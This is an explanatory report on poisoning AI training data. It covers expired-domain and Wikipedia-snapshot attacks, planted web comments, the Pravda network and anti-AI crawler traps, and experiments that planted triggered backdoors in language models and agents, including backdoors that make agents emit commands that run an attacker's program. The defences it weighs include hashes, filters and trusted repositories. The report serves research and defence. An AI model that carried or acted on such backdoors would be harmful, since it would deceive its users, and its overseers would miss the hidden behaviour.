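Many links soon stop working. *LEMoN* (2024) used part of DataComp, another large list of image links, and by November 2024 only 9.96 million of the 12.8 million images in that part were available. A larger DataComp download, described in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), retrieved 76.1% of the images, and only 39.6% were usable after checks for damage and size. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compares 1,000 failed links with 1,000 working ones and reports that the missing images had been slightly larger on average and had shown more faces, so the losses are not quite random.

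Users also replace missing images in different ways. The *Theia* team wanted exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M, so whenever a download failed permanently, their program took another link from the 1.7 million that remained. A second team doing the same a year later would end up with a different 100,000. Because two users of the same list can hold different datasets without any tampering, tampering is harder to notice.

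### Lapsed domains and split-view poisoning

Split-view poisoning can begin with a lapsed domain. If the owner of a web domain stops renewing its registration, anyone can buy the domain. The dataset's list still pairs the old image addresses with their captions, so anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets whatever pictures the buyer puts at those addresses, with the original captions. The buyer can't change the captions, add links to the list, or affect people who have already downloaded the images.

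Carlini and colleagues measured how exposed ten datasets were. They looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out those that speculators already held. The last column of the table gives the minimum share of each dataset's images that someone could have controlled by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar.

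| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
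| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

The first three are collections of faces, and the last three together make up LAION-5B. Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on its release day someone could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links, long enough for some of the domains in the earliest links to expire.

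The paper's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. The estimate uses one registrar's prices from July 2023 and covers only a year's registration of the domains. An attacker would still have to choose images that had the desired effect on a model.

The purchase would also be useless if nobody still downloaded the lists. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for images, answering every one with "not found". They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on those domains and at least half of its requests to the domains were for that dataset. By this measure, people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month and Conceptual Captions 3M at least 29 times a month.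 Over six months, the team recorded more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner of the domains could have poisoned.

To test the effect on a model, the team altered their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten unrelated pictures, they chose 1,000 captions containing a particular word, such as "apple", and substituted the picture for the images paired with them, leaving the captions unchanged. They then trained an image-recognition model on this copy. It gave six of the ten pictures the intended wrong label.

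### The search for real attacks

Split-view poisoning by this route would leave a domain with a new owner and images that had changed since the dataset's release. Carlini and colleagues looked for both signs, using the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one match, owned by a speculator who returned an advertisement in place of every image. A stricter comparison, using cryptographic hashes, flagged two more domains. In both cases, the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and the images had only been saved in a different form.

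They also found no attack on LAION-400M, but this search was weaker. Because the original images no longer existed, the team compared numerical summaries of them with later downloads. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million images looked at least slightly different, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The team examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, so they could easily have missed an attacker who had bought a handful of small domains.

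Some later accounts describe this research as though someone had carried out the attacks. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" among prominent real-world cases and refers to "manipulations" of both. But Carlini and colleagues returned no images from the domains they bought, made no edits to Wikipedia, and tested poisoned images only on their own computers.

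### The cost of checking hashes

Carlini and colleagues warned the makers of all ten datasets and suggested adding a SHA-256 hash of every image. The makers of six, the four LAION lists and the two Conceptual Captions lists, did so. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. These six datasets are no longer exposed in the way the table describes if users turn the check on.

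Many people who download a dataset may not check its hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one of the six could verify them. LAION made its hashes optional because, they wrote, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three more datasets were released without hashes after the first version of their paper. Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. The team replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset released in the previous decade.

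Dataset makers and users have good reason to hesitate over hash checks. A hash check rejects any image that has changed at all, and website owners often resize, crop and compress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would keep a third of the original dataset and 38% of the images users could still download.

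By the table's figure of 0.08% for $1,000, an attacker could have bought about 2,600 images, whereas 1.8 million had changed. A user who ran the check would discard nearly 700 changed images, almost all of them probably harmless, for each one that such an attacker could have replaced. A developer who thinks an attack unlikely might reasonably refuse to run it. But some of the discarded images would be no loss. *LEMoN*, which presents a method for finding wrong captions, reports that some captions no longer fit because the image changed after the maker had indexed it, and a hash check would remove those pairs too.

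An alternative is a perceptual hash, a code computed from an image's general appearance, which usually still matches after the image is resized or compressed. The makers of COYO-700M published perceptual hashes with their list. However, an attacker can design a harmful image to have the same perceptual hash as a harmless one, so the check is better at detecting accidental changes than deliberate attacks.

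A hash is useful only if the maker computed it before the attack. Someone who adds hashes to a five-year-old list by downloading the images again would approve whatever the addresses now return, including anything an attacker has put there. Storing the original images, as the maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* do, avoids most of these problems, but few makers of large datasets have the right to distribute all of their images.

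### Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids automated copying of the live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker adds harmful text before Wikipedia publishes a snapshot, so the poisoned snapshot passes every hash check.

Vandalism on Wikipedia often disappears within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would probably be gone before the next snapshot. But when Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, it made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a regular order over nearly a day. They showed that an outsider could predict when the process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Someone who edited the article shortly before then would have a fair chance of getting the edit into the snapshot, and it would stay there even if an editor reversed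 it on the live page an hour later.

The team estimated that 6.5% of such edits, if well timed, would end up in the snapshot of English Wikipedia. An edit would fail if it came after the article was copied or if an editor reversed it before then. For each article, the team worked out whether the edit would arrive in time and, if so, how likely it was to survive until the copy. They averaged the results over all articles and chose the timing that gave the highest average.

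They had no attacks to observe, so they used Wikipedia's edit history from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversals by typical phrases in editors' comments and assumed each one undid the edit just before it. About 32% of the reversals came more than an hour after that edit.

Some of their assumptions make the 6.5% estimate too high. They ignored Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its power to ban vandals, and they chose the best timing with hindsight. Other choices make the estimate too low. They assumed the time least favourable to the attacker whenever they were unsure when an article had been copied, allowed only one attempt per article, and used a record of reversals, which omits vandalism that nobody noticed. For an attack on the whole encyclopedia, 6.5% is best treated as an upper limit, because bans would stop the attacker long before the last article. The chance of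 success might be higher for someone who targets a few obscure articles and can try repeatedly.

The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English, with estimates ranging from 0.95% to 25.3% and a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

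Wikipedia has become less important in English training data. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model. In Dolma 3, a recent open training collection, it accounts for only 0.067% of the documents, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

### Randomised and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. One was for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order, so that nobody could predict when a particular article would be copied. They estimated that editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, a malicious edit would be in place for roughly a tenth of that time, so about 90% of the targeted articles would be copied without the edit.

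The other defence is for Wikipedia to hold a preliminary snapshot for a day, then apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime before releasing it. According to the team's figures, editors reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would cut the remaining vandalism to a fifth. The corrections would have to come from trusted editors because an attacker might otherwise use the delay to remove good material.

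Both defences depend on somebody noticing the bad edit. Editors watch popular articles closely, but an article on a minor chemical compound, or one in a language with few volunteers, may go unread for months. Random order also helps much less if the attacker uses several accounts to restore the edit each time editors remove it. Neither defence would work against a change that looks correct, such as a plausible but false date. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any resulting change to the snapshots.

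### Web pages without a reference copy

Most text for training language models comes from crawls of the open web, such as Common Crawl's. A user can check that a crawl file is the one Common Crawl released, but there are no approved versions to compare its pages against, and no group of editors reviews the whole web.

That leaves the test of whether many sites agree, which Carlini and colleagues suggested before the NSA did. They left the details to future work. The developer has to decide how similar two passages must be to count as agreeing and, harder still, find out whether the sites are independent. Sites can agree because they copied from each other, as with the wrong Iris values, and an attacker can fake agreement by running many sites.

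An attacker may not need a website, since many pages display text written by strangers. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text from public comments would reach a training dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl. They then replaced real comments with test text in stored copies of the pages and applied the software and filters used for Dolma 3. The text survived extraction from the page 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters. At these rates, comment text from about 0.13% of all pages would reach the dataset (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

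Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. However, this comparison assumes the best case for the attacker, who would have to post on every page with comments to reach 0.13%. Some of those sites would block automated posts, which can't be detected from the stored pages. The calculation also covers only one set of filters. It still shows that a comment under an article can become training data, and that the filters do little to separate planted text from real comments, because real comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the test text. Advertisements did not work as a way to plant text, because their text does not appear in the version of the page that Common Crawl stores.

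The team suggests removing comments before training, or comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier. Removing comments would also remove useful discussion. Comparing crawls shows which comments are new, but not whether they are malicious.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, is the best-known suspected attempt to plant material on the web for AI training. Its websites republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles that year. Pulse-Z cites a later count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, of up to 23,000 articles in a day.

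The network clearly published these pages, but its purpose is less certain. Ridl reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found that the sites had almost no genuine visitors and concluded that their main targets were AI systems. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Pages without readers could also be meant to influence search results or to impress whoever pays for them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

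The most widely repeated evidence of an effect comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes this to the articles entering training data. But NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), wrote of "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, which is what they find when they search the web to answer a question. A chatbot can repeat an article published that morning without any change to its model, and its operator can stop this by blocking the site.

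Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure than NewsGuard. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots with web search, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claims. Thirty-four answers referred to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

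Nearly all the references to Pravda came in response to questions about obscure claims that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than deliberate manipulation. But both could be involved, since someone who publishes thousands of articles a day on neglected topics may be exploiting such gaps on purpose, and the researchers accept that some gaps could be artificial. The audit is good evidence that false answers were uncommon on the questions tested. It can't show whether the articles affected training, because the chatbots could search the web.

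The network's articles have reached Common Crawl, a source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 of the network's English-language articles there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been in one monthly crawl of about two billion pages, they would have made up 0.002% of it. A share that small could still have an effect, since a few hundred documents have been enough to plant a backdoor in experiments. But those experiments taught a model to react to a rare trigger, which is different from changing its answers about a war.

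DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda articles. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and appeared in Common Crawl at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that the RT article was in the training data, but it does not show that the model would repeat the claims when asked about the subject, or that it had learned from Pravda.

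Inclusion in Common Crawl did not guarantee that the model would reproduce a page. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from one site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, during 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. It archived many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, without their text, which loads only in a browser. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models. Its measurements show that the articles are available for training, but the prediction remains untested.

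The network also shows how an agreement check can fail. It publishes the same stories on well over a hundred sites that appear independent, so a developer who merely counted websites would give its claims extra weight. Blocking known addresses works better. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing the network's domains from the data before training, along with others under European sanctions. That protects against sites already identified, but not against new ones or copies of the articles elsewhere.

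### Pages made to mislead crawlers

Some opponents of AI openly try to spoil training data, which makes their intentions easier to establish. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of several of these opponents' tools. Poison Fountain gives crawlers text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which lead a crawler through an endless series of generated pages, mainly to waste its time.

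The researchers searched Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 for eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. Three of the addresses had tool output in the archive, totalling 564 different documents. Nepenthes accounted for 495 of these, a blogger's home-made tarpit for 55, and Poison Fountain for 14. The tools' own developers ran all three addresses. Website owners can also send crawlers to Poison Fountain from their own sites, but the one independent site of this kind that the researchers checked did not appear in the archive.

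They then checked whether any of these pages had passed from the archive into a finished training dataset. FineWeb is a public dataset made by filtering Common Crawl. Two of the 2025 crawls behind it contained 36 Nepenthes pages, and one of those pages was in FineWeb, among more than 443 million documents. The times recorded for the page in the archive and in FineWeb matched to the second, so the tool's output can be traced directly into a released training dataset. A single page of garbled text is unlikely to matter in a dataset of that size.

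The results for code are more worrying. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 of them by hand. Two thirds of the code samples they checked had at least one defect, such as reversed logic or a misused function. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the filters developed for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Those filters are applied to code from public repositories rather than web pages, so the poisoned code would reach them only if someone uploaded it to a repository.

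Poison Fountain's ordinary text passed less often, at rates between 0.1% and 50.8% depending on the filters. One rule, which requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter, caused most of the rejections, and it rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. The filters checked the form of a page rather than whether its contents were true.

Poison Fountain also generates a new response to each request, so a list of hashes of known poison would not catch its output. Developers could block the addresses that its supporters disclose, but would miss any website that sent crawlers to it without disclosing this. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so the output's effect on a model is unknown.

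## How much poisoned text it takes to change a language model

The Pravda articles and Poison Fountain pages make up a tiny share of any web crawl, but experiments show that at least one kind of poisoning works even when there is far more clean text than poisoned text.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or uses tools. Researchers used to describe an attack on pretraining by the percentage of text the attacker controlled, such as 0.1%.

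### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), which reported the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

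The researchers tried to plant a harmless behaviour, making the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which measures how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant obvious damage. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had caused a rise of more than 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few for the attack to work at any size.

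The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of each dataset.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
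|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many as the smallest.

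Two smaller experiments gave the same result. In one, the team continued pretraining an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

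Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. The trigger's near absence from ordinary text probably also matters, because it means clean documents do not teach the model any other response to the trigger.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive fine-tuning, and the German backdoor slowly weakened as the model continued training on clean text. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas an outsider would first have to get them through web crawling and filtering.

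Anthropic argues that getting text into the training data was already the main obstacle for attackers, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make it longer. But a longer page may not be enough. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each training step, poisoning the model took more examples in total, perhaps because the model has to be trained on poisoned text in many separate steps.

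### Harder behaviours and later training

A follow-up study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), tested whether poisoning could make AI agents produce a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's computer. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then gave each model a full course of clean fine-tuning. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the agents produced the command in any test.

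Larger amounts did work. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, and in 50.9% of individual attempts. With a different kind of trigger, the two figures were 10.5% and 1.8%.

This does not refute the earlier study, because the behaviour was harder to learn and had to survive fine-tuning. The documents were also much shorter. The shares that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per document, so their 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as in the earlier study. Their run closest to the earlier study in amount of poisoned text used 2,500 documents, and the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8% for the same model and 20.8% for a smaller model with a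 smaller dataset. Each figure comes from a single run, so they are too erratic to show where a threshold lies.

Two studies of fine-tuning found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed differed widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 poisoned examples were enough to make models answer harmful requests with the single word "Sure" whenever a trigger was present, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden use of a software tool in an agent. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, chance differences between training runs decided the outcome. Developers therefore have no single safe limit for poisoned documents.

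The evidence on whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor made models comply with requests they should have refused, and further training on clean examples of preferred answers switched it off. In Hu and colleagues' work, a similar clean stage left the agents' success rate almost unchanged (92.0% before and 91.3% after). The clean examples in the first case may have worked because they dealt with refusing harmful requests, the behaviour the attacker had altered. Examples of polite and harmless conversation might do little to correct a rule about computer commands.

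Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make models prefer one company over another, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. In Hu and colleagues' main test, the backdoor worked more often in larger models, succeeding on 13.1% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Repeated runs at the middle size ranged from 24% to 84%, but the overall trend is clear. The teams planted very different things, and neither result shows what would happen in a leading commercial model, which is far larger.

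### Medical misinformation

An attacker may want a model to repeat something false to everyone, without a trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in January 2025. They used the Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications.

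According to TechSpot, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the genuine material on the chosen medical topics with it. The resulting models made more errors on those topics and gave more harmful answers on other medical topics. The team then reduced the share of misinformation in stages, down to 0.001% of the training data.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that even with 0.001% poisoned text, harmful answers to prompts meant to draw out errors rose by 4.8%. It does not specify who judged the answers harmful, or whether 4.8% means percentage points or a relative increase. In a summary for physicians, Carew gives a P value of 0.038, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. That narrowly meets the usual 5%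 standard, and the experiment used a single dataset. The result is good reason for concern about small amounts of misinformation, but it is weaker evidence than the 250-document study, which used 72 models.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, so these standard tests did not reveal the problem. Further training to follow instructions did not repair the models. The agents with backdoors were equally hard to spot. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

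The medical study does not show whether the number of false articles or their share of the dataset matters, because reducing the share also reduces the number. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That estimate is based on the share, since 0.001% of 2 trillion tokens is 20 million, or 500 per article. If a fixed number were enough, the attacker would need far fewer articles.

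The share of poisoned text may matter more for false claims than for backdoors, because clean text rarely mentions an attacker's invented trigger, while thousands of genuine articles may contradict a false claim about a drug. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a related case by fine-tuning a model on innocent-looking examples that made it more likely to name Catholicism when asked for a favourite. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about as much effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number.

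### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but every request for one included the name Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German.

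Next, they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 others that the model had written, without the German instruction, for requests with other names or no name. A model fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

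It is strange that numbers can carry a language, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from apparently unrelated output. The effect of clean data does not depend on such transfer. Clarke and colleagues also trained an image classifier on 500 handwritten digits that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When they put the patch on kinds of digit they had never poisoned, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

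Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the model with an ambiguity. The number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the German could belong to either, and training tends to attach it to the task. The clean lists show the same task without any German, which leaves the name as the better clue. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the fraction of the trait, L, that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

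L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists with q = 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is not independent support for the theory.

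The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data will not help the attacker. This held in the number-list experiment, where replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to 0%. The findings are therefore not evidence that a bigger web crawl is more dangerous, because most of a crawl is unrelated to any particular piece of poison, and the researchers did not test pretraining or large language models. The findings matter more to a company that buys or downloads a small set of fine-tuning examples, trains a trial model on that set alone, sees nothing wrong, and then mixes the set with similar examples of its own.

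### Screening as a substitute for protection

A developer who cannot control where text comes from can still try to remove poisoned documents before training. Suppose a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly rejecting 0.1% of the clean documents. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, and the developer would lose about 100,000 clean ones, a small loss. Even a filter that caught only 60% of the poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But an attacker who expected the 99% filter could plant 25,000 documents so that 250 got through.

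Existing filters often do much worse than that. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. The filters were an AI model acting as a judge and three programs that look for unusual text. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples, because the examples read like ordinary material on the same subject.

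Gibberish is probably the easiest poison to remove. Some developers have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting eliminated the gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims. A rewriting model is supposed to preserve the meaning of a text, including any false claims it makes.

Defenders who know about an attack cannot always stop it either. Draganov and colleagues told an AI judge exactly how their poison worked and what it was for, and in another test had a model paraphrase every example. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. However, their main tests used datasets in which every example was poisoned, which is much easier for an attacker than hiding a few documents in a web crawl. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) likewise showed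 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

Some newer methods look for patterns across a whole dataset instead of judging each example separately. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for images with captions, on the reasoning that poisoned examples must have something in common to push a model in the same direction. It suppressed a wide range of attacks in tests with 19 configurations, and kept more clean data than some other methods. It also removed harmless examples from datasets that contained no poison, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to avoid it.

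In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved mathematically that effective poisoning must leave detectable traces. They showed that a poisoned dataset cannot be statistically independent of the clean data it came from, and designed a test that detects this dependence. The guarantee holds however much computing power the attacker has, and the test performed well on labelled image datasets.

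The proof assumes that the source of the data was once clean, which nobody can establish for the whole web. For a fixed file such as Iris, a hash check is simpler, so the test is mainly useful for a trusted source that keeps adding material. The proof also shows only that the test does better than guessing, which is not much help in finding 250 documents among 100 million.

Developers can also examine the trained model. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must commit to the poison before the defender studies the data and the model. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, questioning the trained models sometimes exposed the planted preference, but this worked less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

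Alber and colleagues instead checked each answer as the model produced it. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work. About four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful, but that proportion would fall in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The check does not depend on knowing how the poison got in, so it can also catch errors that poisoning did not cause. But it needs a trustworthy set of facts for comparison, and few subjects have one as thorough as medicine's.

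## Trusted copies and dataset fingerprints

Data filters and tests of finished models look for poison that may already be present. Another approach is to agree in advance on a sound copy of each important dataset and give everyone a way to check their own copy against it. Lohn (2021) proposed this to the US government in *Poison in the Well*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

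### Lohn's case for a trusted repository

Lohn begins by noting that developers write little of a machine-learning system themselves. In 2016 Google's engineers realised that neural networks would let them replace 500,000 lines of code in the company's translation service with 500. Those 500 lines relied on shared resources, which Lohn divides into datasets, pre-trained models and code libraries. One library, TensorFlow, had about four million downloads a month in early 2021. ImageNet, the dominant set of high-resolution images, had more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures, so developers tended to start with it rather than make their own.

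Lohn sees this shared dependence as a security weakness, though the examples of real attacks come from ordinary software. In 2018 an attacker stole the password of SSH Decorator's developer and changed the code of the library, which is used for secure connections, to send out users' secret keys. The volunteer behind Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, got tired of managing it and handed it to another volunteer, who immediately altered it to steal Bitcoin. These cases make similar attacks on datasets believable but don't show how likely they are, and Lohn accepts that it is hard to know how serious the risk is.

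Lohn recommends that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies list the datasets, models and libraries that critical systems use most often. A separate repository would hold known-good versions, and researchers could score each one by their confidence in its security and reliability. Even without the repository, the list could include a hash of each resource so that system designers could check their downloads.

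The list is necessary because nobody could inspect everything. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes an automated search of all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets for working passwords and access keys. The search found 221,303 such credentials in 6,003 datasets. Credentials are easy to recognise, and a reviewer looking for subtly false labels would need far longer. Lohn's criterion of use in critical systems would also leave out low-stakes datasets such as Iris.

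### Why an MD5 match can prove little

Lohn reported that machine-learning libraries generally did not check hashes, although other fields did so routinely. The libraries that did often used MD5, which researchers had broken about 15 years earlier.

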